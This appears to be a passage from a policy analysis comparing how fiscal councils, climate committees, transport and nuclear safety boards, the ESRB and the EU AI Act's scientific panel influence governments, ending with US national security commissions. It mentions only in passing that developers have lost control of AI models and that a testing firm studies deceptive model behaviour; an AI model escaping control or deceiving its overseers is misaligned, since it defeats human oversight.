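They call their evidence tentative for several reasons. Most of the councils were only a few years old. The sample was too small to show whether older councils did better than newer ones, or whether councils that countries chose to create did better than those created under outside pressure. They also looked for a variable that would separate a council's effect from the effect of whatever had led the country to create it, but found no suitable one. A government under closer scrutiny might also turn to creative accounting, which would not show up in the data.

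Other estimates also show a benefit, but its size varies. In the 2017 paper, Beetsma and colleagues similarly analyzed EU countries from 1999 to 2016 and found that errors in primary balance forecasts were 0.68% of GDP smaller with a council. With a standard error of 0.17, this estimate is much more precise than the one from 2018. Overlapping teams using similar data thus estimated effects of 0.7 and 1.1, so the true size is uncertain even if the effect is real. The 2021 revision also cites a 2019 study by the economist W. H. Reuter, who found better compliance with fiscal rules in countries with a council. Reuter had supplied the compliance data for the IMF study, so his result is not a fully independent check.

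### Journalists and investors

A report can influence voters only if they hear about it. *How visible are independent fiscal institutions in public debate?*, published by the Brussels think tank Bruegel, counted how often leading national media mentioned the fiscal councils of 18 EU countries. Between 2012 and 2018, the yearly average ranged from three mentions for Malta's council to 6,142 for the UK's Office for Budget Responsibility, with a median of 162. Spain's council, created during the same period, averaged 3,459, more than twice as many as the Dutch one, which dates from 1945.

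Coverage of Italy's council rose each autumn, when parliament debated the budget, and especially in 2018, when it correctly criticised the government's forecasts as too optimistic. Spain's council made news when it published reports of its own on subjects such as social security and regional budgets.

These counts measure a council's fame better than its influence. A council may be quiet because the public finances are healthy, and one that raises the alarm every month may be ignored when a really dangerous budget arrives. Bruegel therefore advises councils to speak when it matters rather than as often as possible.

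Investors are a less dependable audience than the theory might suggest. In principle, a critical report damages a government's reputation, and lenders then charge it more to borrow. *Independent Fiscal Institutions in the EU Fiscal Framework* (2019) summarises a warning from Debrun himself that this pressure will not always correct unsustainable budgets. Investors can have more influence over a company. OpenAI shelved its plan for erotic chats only after investors and staff joined its well-being council in objecting.

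### The Climate Change Committee in Parliament

The best evidence on how legislators use advice comes from the UK's Climate Change Committee (CCC). Averchenkova, Fankhauser and Finnegan (2021), in *The influence of climate change advisory bodies on political debates*, collected every mention of the committee in UK parliamentary proceedings from 2008 to 2018 to find out who used its work and for what purpose.

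Politicians from all the major parties cited the CCC, and its influence on debates grew over the decade. They used its analysis in debates on carbon budgets, on which the law requires it to advise, and in wider debates on energy policy and flood defence spending. Most who mentioned it supported it. They used its figures to hold the government to account and to argue for more ambitious climate policy.

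The study distinguishes three roles that such a body can play. A "knowledge broker" gives policymakers trusted information, a "policy entrepreneur" promotes its own policies, and a "legitimiser" gives ministers a justification for what they have already decided. Averchenkova and colleagues conclude that the CCC was mainly a knowledge broker and at times a policy entrepreneur, and they found little evidence that it was a legitimiser.

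That last finding counts against the sceptics' claim that governments use advisers as cover. If ministers had mostly wanted cover, they should often have quoted the committee to defend settled plans. But ministers can also use a committee as cover outside Parliament, in press interviews, or by pointing to its existence without citing its analysis. One of the three authors had also served on the CCC.

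It is unclear how far the British result applies elsewhere. More than 40 countries have created climate advisory bodies, according to the Tyndall Centre's *How to boost the policy impact of climate advisory bodies*. Chan, Averchenkova and Keuschnigg report evidence from a range of countries that such bodies improve policymaking, public debate and government accountability. Denmark may be an exception. Its climate council had little influence on policy, according to a 2021 study by Lockwood cited in ScienceBrief's *Independent expert advisory bodies facilitate ambitious climate policy responses*. Danish parties commit themselves to climate policy through agreements with each other, so they may have less need for outside scrutiny.

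### Objections and replies

Countries that create councils may already be careful with money, in which case the council would be a result of good budgeting rather than a cause. The IMF study partly addresses this by comparing each country before and after it had a council, since a lasting habit of thrift would affect both periods equally. Many governments also had little choice about creating a council. The study attributes 18 of the world's 39 councils, all 18 in Europe, to outside pressure, mostly from EU law.

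The reply is incomplete, since a country's attitude to debt can change. A government that takes office after a debt crisis may create a council and cut its deficit in the same year because voters now want both. The EU was also tightening its other budget rules when it required members to have independent monitors. Comparing imposed councils with home-grown ones could separate these explanations, but the sample was too small for this comparison and some others.

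Critics also object that a politician can cite advice without following it. An opposition member who quotes the CCC against a minister may only want to embarrass the minister, and might ignore the same advice in office. The count of mentions does not measure how many of the committee's recommendations the government accepted. Horvath found a similar weakness in surveys of EU fiscal councils from 2015. Many councils had very weak links with their legislatures, and governments often failed to follow up their reports properly.

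Defenders can reply that a minister may change a plan before the council has a chance to criticize it. In that case the advice has worked, but Parliament has nothing to quote and the council has no follow-up to record. Budget data are more useful than counts of mentions for detecting such a change, because it would affect forecasts and deficits. Even tentative evidence of better forecasts therefore supports this view more than thousands of newspaper stories do.

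The most important objection for AI is that the advice may be slow or impossible to check. A budget forecast can be compared with the outcome within about a year, so after a decade voters can tell whether a fiscal council is usually right. A warning that AI systems could cause a catastrophe may never be tested in this way. If no catastrophe follows, the adviser may have been wrong, the world may have been lucky, or the warning may have led someone to prevent it. In the model, voters give a report less weight when they think it is imprecise. If they believe the council's typical error is £30 billion instead of £5 billion, a hidden £1 billion raises apparent competence by £0.47 billion, almost as much as with no council at all.

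Many claims about AI are easier to check than long-range warnings. A second team can test whether a model helps with a cyberattack or whether a user can bypass its safeguards. Advisers can also predict what models will be able to do within a year and later publish how accurate they were. These checks give outsiders some reason to trust or distrust the people who give long-range warnings, though they don't prove that the warnings are right.

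Climate advice also mixes long-range and short-range claims. Anyone can check whether emissions fell last year and whether ministers adopted the policies they promised, though not yet whether the CCC is right about the second half of the century. Politicians of all parties came to rely on the committee even though they could check only its short-range claims. An AI body could likewise report each year on whether a government had hired the staff, run the tests and rehearsed the emergency plans that it had announced. Legislators and voters could use those reports only if the body published them.

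## The view that advice works when someone must answer it

The first two views are about advisers and their audiences, while the third gives more weight to the rules that bind whoever receives the advice. Its supporters accept that an advisory body cannot order anyone to act. They argue that this matters less if the law names who must answer, sets a deadline, requires public reasons for a refusal, has someone check what happened afterwards, and lets a second institution act if the answer is poor.

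Each of these rules removes a way of ignoring advice. Naming who must respond prevents two departments from each treating a recommendation as the other's business. A deadline stops a minister from waiting until the advisers have disbanded. Critics can test reasons that are made public, so a minister who refuses because of cost has to defend the figure. Follow-up exposes broken promises, and a legislature can pass a law or provide money when a minister won't act.

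A duty to respond also makes refusing advice politically riskier. Suppose that adopting a safety measure would take a minister 5 units of political effort, and that there is a 10% chance of an accident that the measure would prevent. If the minister can plead ignorance of the advice, an accident might bring 20 units of blame. The expected blame for doing nothing is then 2 units, which is less than the effort of adopting the measure, so the minister does nothing. A signed refusal might raise the blame to 60 units and the expected blame to 6, giving the minister a reason to adopt the measure.

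By the same arithmetic, a minister who puts the chance of an accident at 1% expects to lose only 0.6 by signing a refusal. The duty to answer should therefore work best against dangers that recur, such as plane crashes, and worst against a catastrophe that no official has ever seen.

### The National Transportation Safety Board

The NTSB investigates civil aviation accidents in the United States and serious accidents on railways, roads, waterways and pipelines. Its investigators can inspect wreckage, copy records and subpoena witnesses. Airlines, manufacturers and unions may lend technical staff to an investigation, but only the Board's members, whom the President nominates and the Senate confirms, vote on the probable cause and the recommendations. Each recommendation has a number and goes to an organisation that could carry it out.

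When that organisation is the Department of Transportation, the US Code gives the Secretary 90 days to reply formally by adopting the whole recommendation, adopting part of it, or refusing it. The Secretary must propose a timetable for anything adopted and give detailed reasons for anything refused. The department's internal *DOT Order 2000.2* (2026) shortens the deadline to 30 days for recommendations that the NTSB calls urgent. The NTSB must post every recommendation and reply in a free online database.

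Only the Secretary has this statutory duty. An airline or a state government can leave a recommendation unanswered, although the NTSB will record that too.

The NTSB then grades the reply, and it grades the addressee again as work proceeds. These are the main grades:

| Status | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Open – Await Response | The addressee has not replied yet |
| Open – Acceptable Response | The addressee plans suitable action but has not finished it |
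| Open – Unacceptable Response | The NTSB disagrees with the reply and is still pressing for action |
| Closed – Acceptable Action | The addressee has done what the NTSB recommended |
| Closed – Acceptable Alternate Action | The addressee has met the aim in another way |
| Closed – Unacceptable Action | The addressee has not done enough, and the NTSB has stopped pressing |
| Closed – Reconsidered | The addressee has persuaded the NTSB that the recommendation was mistaken or unnecessary |

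Under this system, the addressee cannot close a recommendation by promising to act on it or by declaring it finished. Meta, by contrast, can list its Oversight Board's recommendations as "Complete" on its own authority.

Congress is the second institution. Each year the Secretary must send it a report listing the NTSB recommendations about airlines that the department has accepted but not completed, and those it refused in the past year. The report must explain any missed deadlines and give reasons for the refusals. Members of Congress who want to press the department to act can start from this list.

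### The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board

Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988, when the country's ageing nuclear weapons plants had serious safety problems and the Energy Department was largely regulating itself. The US Code requires the Board to investigate dangerous events and practices at these plants and to recommend specific measures to the Secretary of Energy. The Board can subpoena witnesses and require the Secretary to send it reports, but it cannot close a plant or fine a contractor.

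The procedure for its recommendations goes further than the NTSB's, because the duty continues after the reply:

1. The Board sends the Secretary a draft at least 30 days before the formal recommendation, a step set out in Counsel Stack's *Board recommendations*, an online copy of the statute. The Secretary can comment on the draft.
2. The Board sends the final version and publishes it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, where it invites public comment.
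3. The Secretary has 45 days to accept or reject the recommendation, in whole or in part, and must publish the answer. The Board can allow up to 45 days more.
4. If the Secretary rejects any of it, the Board can repeat or revise its advice. The Secretary then has 30 days to make a final decision, and must publish the reasons and send them to committees of Congress.
5. For whatever the Secretary accepts, the department has 90 days to produce an implementation plan, with a possible extension of 45 days.
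6. The department should finish the work within a year of sending the plan. If it can't, the Secretary must tell Congress why and when the work will be done.

A Secretary who rejects the Board's advice must therefore reject it twice, the second time after seeing the Board's response to the first rejection. If the Board finds an imminent or severe threat to public health and safety, it also sends its recommendation to the President, who decides whether to accept it.

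Beyond the duty to reply, the statute requires a Secretary who finds a recommendation impracticable for budgetary reasons to report that to the President and Congress. The Board has no budgetary authority, but the people who have it learn that a lack of money is blocking a safety measure. According to the US Code, the Board's annual report to Congress is due at the same time as the President's budget, and its recipients include the committees that decide on spending.

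### The European Systemic Risk Board

The European Union set up the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) in 2010, after the financial crisis, to look for dangers to the financial system as a whole. Central bank governors and financial supervisors sit on it. It has no power over banks, so it issues warnings and recommendations to governments, national supervisors and EU bodies.

The founding regulation of the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) contains an "act or explain" rule. A recommendation needs two thirds of the votes cast and must include a timetable for the response. The addressee must then tell the ESRB and the Council, made up of member states' ministers, what it has done or justify doing nothing. ESRB assessors grade action from fully compliant to non-compliant, and inaction as sufficiently or insufficiently explained. If the explanation is inadequate, the ESRB informs the addressee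 and the Council. If the recommendation was public, the European Parliament can also invite the ESRB's chair to present that finding.

Only the ESRB's recommendations require an answer, so it can start with a warning and then escalate to a recommendation. In 2016 it warned eight countries about risks in their housing markets. Three years later it judged that six of them had not done enough about the risks and sent them recommendations.

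The ESRB's rule is weaker than the American ones in two ways. Publication is optional and needs another two-thirds vote, so a recipient may be able to explain itself without voters or investors knowing. Many of the people who vote on the ESRB's decisions also run the authorities that receive its recommendations, which could make them lenient with each other.

### The EU's scientific panel on AI

The EU's AI Act created the nearest equivalent for frontier AI, a scientific panel of independent experts. The panel advises the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the panel's working rules. It can have up to 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms in a personal capacity. The Commission selects them after a public call and appoints the chair and vice-chair on the members' recommendation.

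Each EU country, along with Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, is to have between one and three members if it has qualified applicants. At least four fifths of the panel must come from these countries. In *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, Kai Zenner (2025), an adviser in the European Parliament, criticised the quotas. He doubted that countries as small as Malta and Cyprus would all have a suitable expert, and wanted people who had tested advanced models independently of the companies that build them. The panel the European Commission chose includes some people with this experience, such as Marius Hobbhahn, a founder of Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. Going by the Commission's list, 11 of the 60 members come from outside the quota countries, one fewer than the maximum.

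During their term, members may not have a job or contract with an AI provider that could affect their independence. They must declare any interest that might reasonably appear to compromise them, including the interests of close family, and the Commission publishes the declarations. Former employees of AI companies can serve. The rule does not mention contracts between a company and a member's employer, though testing organisations often work with the developers whose models they test. The public declarations are the main safeguard against conflicts of interest from those contracts.

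The panel depends on the AI Office. The AI Office and the Commission's research centre provide its secretariat, and the panel needs the secretariat's agreement to adopt rules of procedure. Members are paid only for tasks the AI Office requests, so they would apparently not be paid for preparing an alert on their own initiative.

### What an alert obliges the Commission to do

The panel's strongest tool is the "qualified alert", a formal notice to the AI Office about a general-purpose model. According to *Article 90*, a European Commission page that reproduces this part of the AI Act, the panel can issue one if it has reason to suspect that the model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model meets those conditions if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

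Suspicion is a low standard of proof, but a majority of all members, currently 31 of 60, must vote for the alert. The alert must name a contact at the provider and give the facts and the panel's reasons.

The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to act. It can ask the panel for more information before deciding, and the alert does not count as complete until that information arrives, so the process can take longer.

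The Commission has considerable powers to act on an alert if it chooses. *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), a July overview from artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains that the Commission can demand documents from the provider, evaluate the model and request measures. It can also designate the model as one with systemic risk, which obliges the provider to assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. If the AI Office decides to act, the secretariat appoints three panel members to advise on the measures.

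But the Commission doesn't have to do any of this, because Article 90 provides only that it "may" use its powers. If the AI Office decides not to act, it must close the alert under the implementing regulation. The regulation doesn't require the office to give the panel reasons, publish the decision or inform the member states' representatives on the AI Board. EU institutions have a general duty to give reasons for their decisions, and a court might apply that duty to a closed alert, but nobody has tested this.

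The AI Office doesn't have to explain why it won't investigate a model that a majority of the panel suspects of being dangerous. This is odd because the same regulation requires reasons in less serious cases. If a third of its members support it, the panel can ask the Office to obtain information from a provider. If the Office refuses, it must give the panel its reasons, and it must regularly report such requests and decisions to the AI Board. It must also give reasons when it turns down a national authority that wants the panel's help.

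Panel members would also find it hard to make up for this by going public. The regulation requires the secretariat to publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, with exceptions for trade secrets and the EU's strategic interests, but it does not specify whether an alert counts as an opinion or recommendation. Members are not allowed to disclose confidential information they acquire through their work, and evidence about an unreleased model would often be confidential.

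### The panel's first months

The panel was slow to start. In 2025 the regulatory news service MLex reported that the Commission was relying on the panel's alerts to investigate possible violations in the year before its enforcement powers took effect. Applications closed in September 2025, but the Commission did not appoint the members until 1 June 2026. The panel could therefore have sent alerts for at most two months before the Commission's powers began on 2 August.

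The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers had lost control of models, and met in person for the first time on 23 November. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that between the two meetings members contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic about such incidents. At the November meeting, members were still deciding the scope of their first projects, on subjects such as cyber risk and harmful manipulation.

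No public sign of a qualified alert had appeared by early December 2026, and the Commission's account of the November meeting does not mention one. A confidential alert is still possible, since neither the Commission nor the panel has to announce one.

So far, the panel has influenced the Commission through ordinary cooperation. This may be the better route while the two agree, because a question in an official request reaches a company sooner than an alert that needs 31 votes. The alert matters when they disagree, which they have not visibly done yet.

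Three organisations, joined by researchers and two members of the European Parliament, have already urged EU leaders in an open letter to follow the information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). No rule obliges the Commission to take those steps, even if the panel recommends them.

### AI bodies that nobody has to answer

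Most other AI bodies lack even the two-week deadline. The table compares the designs on the features that supporters of this view consider most important.

| Body | Who must answer | Deadline | Reasons for refusal | Who judges the answer | Who else can act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB | Transportation Secretary | 90 days | Required and public | The NTSB | Congress |
| Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board | Energy Secretary | 45 days, extendable | Required and public | The Board | Congress, and the President on severe threats |
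| ESRB | Whoever receives a recommendation | Set in each recommendation | Required, not always public | The ESRB | The Council and national governments |
| EU scientific panel (alerts) | The AI Office | Two weeks from a complete alert | Not specified | Nobody | Nobody named |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Meta | 60 days | Public reply required | The Board and Meta, separately | Nobody named |
| UN scientific panel, International AI Safety Report, national safety institutes | Nobody | None | None | Nobody | Nobody named |

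Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, sits on the EU panel and chairs the International AI Safety Report. If he and 30 colleagues on the panel suspect that a model is dangerous, the AI Office has to make a decision. But if the International AI Safety Report reaches the same conclusion, governments can do nothing, and nobody will be able to tell whether they disagreed with it or never read it.

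A duty to respond would need to be adapted for some AI bodies. The UN panel cannot prescribe policy, so governments could be required to state what they are doing about each major risk it identifies. When a safety institute tests a model, the developer would be the natural one to respond. The developer could be required to report, before release, whether it had fixed each serious flaw, and a regulator or legislature would need to see the report even if the public could not.

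### Objections to the duty to respond

An official can satisfy a duty to respond without changing anything, as when UK ministers promise the Climate Change Committee that they will "explore" a proposal. A department can keep sending such replies indefinitely. The American designs partly address this in two ways. The NTSB can grade an evasive reply as unacceptable and leave the recommendation open, and the Energy Secretary has to follow an acceptance with a plan and then with completed work or an explanation to Congress. The EU panel has neither remedy, because it has no formal role once the AI Office closes an alert.

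Even a bad grade may have no effect for a long time. After a fatal collision in Connecticut in 1969, the NTSB began calling for systems that automatically stop a train before it hits another. Congress did not require them on major lines until 2008, weeks after a collision in Los Angeles killed 25 people, and the railways finished installing them in 2020. The recommendations did not make Congress ready to act, but they gave it a remedy to legislate once it was. The NTSB's adoption rate, which the next section examines, has to be read with such delays in mind.

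Critics also point out that replies take up staff time that could go into safety work. The burden grows with the number of recommendations and the number of people who must answer them. If the UN panel made ten recommendations a year and all 193 member states had to answer each one, its 40 members would receive 1,930 replies a year. The panel could not assess that many properly, and many governments would probably send the same letter every year.

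The existing designs limit the burden by making formal advice harder to issue. The ESRB needs a two-thirds majority, and the EU panel needs a majority of all its members. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board has to show the Secretary a draft, so the two sides can correct errors before the formal procedure starts. These hurdles can also hold back a warning that only a minority of experts believes. The EU panel's lower threshold for information requests, one third of its members, is a sensible compromise because it lets a minority look for evidence that might persuade the rest.

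A legislature can also repeal the duty to answer, and Congress has done so in part. FindLaw's *Secretary of Transportation's responses to safety recommendations*, a copy of the statute from January 2024, still includes a requirement that the Secretary report to Congress on the department's progress with certain recommendations. The NTSB had to comment on the report within 90 days. A May 2024 law removed that reporting requirement but kept the Secretary's duty to reply to recommendations within 90 days, which dates from 1975. It also required the NTSB to put the replies online for free.

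By contrast, Congress backed the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board after the Energy Department issued an order in 2018 restricting the Board's access to the department's sites and staff. The Board's statute had promised "ready access". In December 2019 Congress amended it to require "prompt and unfettered access", whatever hazard category the department gives a facility. The Board could not overturn the order itself, but it had a statute that Congress could amend, and congressional committees were used to receiving its reports.

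A duty in a statute is therefore safer than a company's promise, which the company can withdraw on its own. In the EU, the panel's right to issue alerts is in the AI Act, so only the Parliament and the Council can remove it. The two-week deadline is in the implementing regulation, which the Commission can change with the agreement of a committee of member states. The Commission could probably add a duty to give reasons in the same way.

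These rules don't help if the panel has no members. The first panel's terms end in mid-2028, and the Commission took almost nine months after applications closed to appoint it. A similar delay next time would leave nobody to send an alert.

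## How often recommendations are adopted and what predicts it

A legal duty to respond is not enough to get advice adopted. UK ministers must by law answer the Climate Change Committee (CCC), and the US Transportation Secretary must answer the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). UK ministers accepted 23% of the CCC's recommendations over 12 years, while the NTSB reported an acceptance rate of about 82% for two decades. Most of the gap probably comes from differences in what the two bodies ask for and how people score the answers.

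### How UK ministers answered the Climate Change Committee

*The policy impact of climate change advisory bodies* (Dudley, Holmes and colleagues, 2026) matches the CCC's recommendations with the government's written replies. It covers 592 of the 700 recommendations the CCC made in its progress reports from 2009 to 2020. The rest are mostly advice on adapting to a warmer climate, including advice from before 2015, the year the government first had to reply on that subject.

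The lead researcher's doctoral thesis, *The UK Climate Change Committee, 2009 to 2020* (Dudley, 2023), uses the same data and contains the full counts.

| Government's reply | Advice on cutting emissions | Advice on adaptation | All | Share of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted in full | 5 | 7 | 12 | 2% |
| Accepted in part | 100 | 22 | 122 | 21% |
| Non-committal | 153 | 26 | 179 | 30% |
| Rejected in part | 209 | 48 | 257 | 43% |
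| Rejected in full | 17 | 5 | 22 | 4% |
| Total | 484 | 108 | 592 | 100% |

The 12 full acceptances are 2% of all replies and 9% of the 134 acceptances. The article's abstract and CAST's *When do policymakers accept and reject policy recommendations* (2025), a briefing from the climate research centre that took part in the project, both wrongly describe them as 2% of the accepted recommendations.

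Ministers gave a plain yes or no to only 34 of the 592 recommendations, so the acceptance rate depends heavily on how the researchers classified the other 94%. They scored a reply as a partial acceptance if ministers agreed with the general aim but not the details, took up one part and ignored another, or credited someone else's work for the decision. They usually scored it as a partial rejection if ministers avoided the point or said existing policy already covered the matter. In 2019, for example, the CCC asked for contingency plans in case low-carbon power projects were delayed or cancelled, and ministers answered with a page about existing market schemes and progress at the Hinkley Point C nuclear plant.

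A government that scores itself can reach a very different total. The UK Government's *Accelerating to net zero*, a later reply to the CCC, claims that ministers were already "acting or partially acting" on all 35 of the CCC's recommendations. Policy had changed by then, but using a category as loose as "partially acting" would also have raised the earlier score.

Ministers accepted 43% of the CCC's advice on emissions in 2009–2011, but only 18% in 2012–2020. In 2019 they accepted one recommendation out of 48. People who had worked for the CCC told Dudley that ministers were reluctant to refuse its advice during a "honeymoon period" just after Parliament passed the Climate Change Act with broad support. The CCC also moved from power stations to homes and heavy industry, where its proposals affected households and jobs more directly. The duty to respond can't explain the fall, because ministers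 had to reply throughout.

The CCC has done better with its advice on overall targets, which the study does not cover. Ministers accepted the CCC's headline proposal to cut emissions by about 87% in 2038–2042, and Parliament passed it into law, according to Zemo Partnership's *Government publishes response to Seventh Carbon Budget + receives approval from Parliament* (2026). One official told Dudley that setting a target was "a lot easier than agreeing to specific policies".

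### What predicted acceptance

Dudley and colleagues used logistic regression to estimate how each feature of a recommendation changed the odds of acceptance, holding the other features constant. The odds are the chance of acceptance divided by the chance of any other reply. In the table, a number above 1 means the feature was associated with higher odds of acceptance. The ranges are calculated from the standard errors in the thesis. A range that includes 1 means the feature may have made no difference.

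| Feature of the recommendation | Type of advice | Odds of acceptance multiplied by | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers several sectors | Emissions | 4.43 | 2.1 to 9.1 |
| Concerns buildings | Emissions | 0.47 | 0.23 to 0.95 |
| Includes a delivery target | Emissions | 0.41 | 0.23 to 0.74 |
| Repeats earlier advice | Emissions | 1.24 | 0.8 to 2.0 |
| Repeats earlier advice | Adaptation | 4.46 | 1.4 to 14.2 |
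| Asks for several actions | Emissions | 1.10 | 0.7 to 1.8 |
| Asks for several actions | Adaptation | 0.45 | 0.2 to 1.3 |

The article describes cross-sector advice as "over four-times more likely" to win acceptance, but the figure behind this, 4.43, is an odds ratio. If advice about a single sector had a 20% chance of acceptance, its odds would be 0.25. Cross-sector advice would then have odds of 1.11 (0.25 × 4.43), or a 53% chance, about two and a half times as high.

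The result for repetition is less certain. It comes from a model with 15 features and only 29 acceptances, which is why the range is so wide. Repetition also made no clear difference to whether advice on emissions was accepted.

Dudley and colleagues also suggest that advisers name a clear addressee and a specific action. The Tyndall Centre reports that accepted recommendations were more likely to have both, but neither feature significantly predicted acceptance in the thesis's regressions. Emissions advice did have twice the odds of rejection if the CCC addressed it to a department not responsible for climate policy. Adaptation advice that asked for several actions had 2.4 times the odds of rejection, though this narrowly missed statistical significance. Naming one department and one action is still sensible, because it makes an evasive reply easier to spot.

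Dudley also interviewed 36 people, mostly from the CCC and the government. The interviewees thought ministers found cross-sector advice easier to accept because it was vaguer and committed them to less. They also said officials preferred advice that fitted existing policy, because other departments had to agree to the reply and would not object to something the government was already doing. This is what sceptics would expect. A committee could probably raise its acceptance rate by dropping its targets and asking for less, but it would change less as a result.

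Repeating a recommendation helped because evidence and public support could build up between reports, and a more sympathetic minister might arrive. Officials also complained that the three months they had to reply were too short to work out what a new proposal would involve, so they often rejected it or avoided a commitment the first time. By the next report, they had worked out what it would involve. A tight deadline can therefore lead a government to reject advice it might have accepted with more time.

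Together, these features explained only about 19% of the variation in acceptance of emissions advice and 36% for adaptation advice, on a standard approximate measure. Dudley concluded that outside conditions mattered more, especially the government's priorities, its existing policies and support from interested groups. Extreme weather also helped. One official remembered her minister pressing colleagues to take adaptation seriously during heatwaves and floods.

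### The NTSB's acceptance rate

NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* lists an acceptance rate of 80.5% in 1988 and 82.2% in 2008, with no rate above 82.5% in between. These figures are probably running totals, which one bad year would barely change, because rates for each year's recommendations alone would normally vary more.

NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* lists 131 new recommendations for 2025, the latest year with figures. It also lists 67 closures that year as acceptable and 9 as unacceptable, so 88% of these closures were acceptable. But the NTSB counts closures by recipient, so one recommendation sent to ten railways can count as ten closures. The 88% also excludes recommendations that are still open, and closing one usually takes several years.

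Figures for single regulators are mostly lower, and they measure different things. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, has claimed that it and the NTSB agree on a course of action about 80% of the time, according to the aviation journalist Pimentel. Agreeing on an action is easier than carrying it out. In 1996 Congress's audit office, now the Government Accountability Office, found that the FAA had implemented 64% of a set of recommendations from several bodies. InvestigateTV's *Up in the Air* analysed the NTSB's aviation recommendations since 2000, including 1,396 to the FAA. The NTSB had closed nearly a quarter of those 1,396 as unacceptable or replaced them with new ones after a later crash.

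The Federal Railroad Administration had acted on a far smaller share of its NTSB recommendations, five of 81 (6%), according to the journalism centre's analysis described in *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026). The 81 may include recommendations the regulator is still working on. Even so, the contrast suggests that adoption depends heavily on which agency receives the recommendations, since the adviser and its procedure are the same.

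### Why the rates differ so much

Many NTSB recommendations ask for a small, specific change. In September 2022 a DHC-3 seaplane crashed near Mutiny Bay in Washington State, killing all ten people aboard. A lock ring was missing from a part that controls the plane's pitch, and the part came unscrewed in flight. The NTSB asked the manufacturer, De Havilland Canada, to improve the maintenance manual and to warn operators about unapproved seals. The company did both, and its new manual requires mechanics to replace the ring whenever they repair or dismantle the part. The NTSB closed the three recommendations in April 2026.

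Some of the NTSB's requests are even smaller. Its *Annual Report to Congress 2025* lists as adopted a recommendation that led a trade association to tell its members about a passenger boat fire in Boston and the lessons from it.

The CCC more often asks for changes that affect a whole industry. Between 2011 and 2020 it called at least ten times for action on overheating in buildings, usually through a new standard or regulation, but the government accepted none of these recommendations. Ministers wanted to know the costs and benefits first. In 2021 they published a plan to reduce overheating, after years of warmer summers and news reports of heatwave deaths.

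The NTSB also has the advantage of advising after an accident has shown that the danger is real, but that doesn't always get its recommendations adopted. After an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, the Transportation Secretary acted immediately on the NTSB's urgent recommendations. The final report a year later made 50 recommendations, many of them harder to carry out. Six months after that, the NTSB's chairwoman complained that the country was "no closer" to fixing many of the serious safety gaps behind the crash (Homendy, 2026, *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*). Congress had made progress on some of them but had gone into its August recess without passing a final bill.

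Differences in scoring also explain part of the gap. The NTSB grades responses to its own recommendations, accepts other ways of achieving the same aim, and can exchange letters for years before closing a case. The CCC study records a single written reply, due within three months of the advice. This difference in timing has a limited effect on the comparison. If the 179 non-committal replies are treated as undecided and excluded, the CCC's acceptance rate rises only to 32%.

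The NTSB's 82% figure is weaker evidence for a duty to respond than it seems. De Havilland Canada had no duty under US law to answer, yet it carried out all three recommendations. The railway regulator acted on very few, although the head of its department must answer within 90 days. Both cases are hand-picked, the first from an NTSB page about its successes and the second from journalists investigating failures, but they show that a duty to respond is neither necessary for adoption nor enough to ensure it. The duty does reliably produce a reply that other people can check. None of these studies compared similar recommendations with and without a duty to respond, so its effect on adoption remains unknown.

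### Commissions on US national security

Temporary commissions are a useful comparison because they usually have no right to a reply. *The Impact of National Security Commissions* (Tama, 2011) covers all 51 that reported on US national security between 1981 and 2006. It includes only panels with purely advisory powers, at least one private citizen as a member, and a mandate to report within four years.

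Tama measured commissions' impact in two ways, according to reviews of his book in Holsti, Dahl and colleagues (2012), *Roundtable, Volume III, No. 16*. He interviewed 209 commissioners, staff members and other officials, and asked them to rate a commission's impact on policy from 1 (none) to 5 (very large). He also checked whether the government had adopted the main recommendations, wholly or partly, within two years.

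The median score was 2.95. The 9/11 Commission scored highest, at 4.61, and a 1992 commission on women in the armed forces scored lowest, at 1.33.

Tama's results largely confirmed his expectations that commissions would have more impact if they followed a crisis, if the executive branch had created them, and if they had a narrow mandate. A crisis mattered most. It creates demand for reform, but politicians may still disagree about which reform, and a respected bipartisan panel can give them one proposal to unite behind. Executive commissions tend to start sooner and have fewer ideological divisions, so they can report while the demand lasts. A narrow mandate also speeds up the work and leaves fewer interest groups to satisfy.

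Tama also tested whether commissions with more expertise had more impact, and found that political credibility mattered more. It also helped if commissioners agreed and then campaigned for their proposals. Agreement alone can't explain much of the difference between commissions, because more than two thirds of those Tama studied issued unanimous reports (The Wilson Quarterly, 2011). Campaigning is rarer. The 9/11 commissioners kept campaigning with private money after their commission officially closed, but Harold Brown, who led an inquiry into the intelligence agencies in the 1990s, admitted to Tama that "We didn't make a big push".

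None of these conditions is strictly required. Congress, not the executive branch, created the 9/11 Commission. Fifty-one commissions are also a small sample for separating the effects of several influences, and many of the people who rated the commissions had served on them.

Tama's two-year limit can make a commission look influential when its timing was merely lucky. In January 2001 the Hart-Rudman Commission warned of a catastrophic terrorist attack on the United States and proposed a homeland security agency. The *New York Times* published no article about the warnings, and President Bush and Vice President Cheney declined a briefing. After the September attacks, Congress already had the proposal to draw on, and it created the Department of Homeland Security in November 2002. If the attacks had come three years later, the same proposal would have fallen outside the two-year limit.

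Tama's measures also don't cover what happens after a recommendation is adopted. The reviewers point out that his method counts a panel on the 1998 bombings of US embassies in East Africa as a success because it led to more money for embassy security, though it did not change how Americans saw the threat of terrorism before 2001. Congress adopted the 9/11 Commission's proposal for a director of national intelligence but did not give the director real control over budgets and staff.

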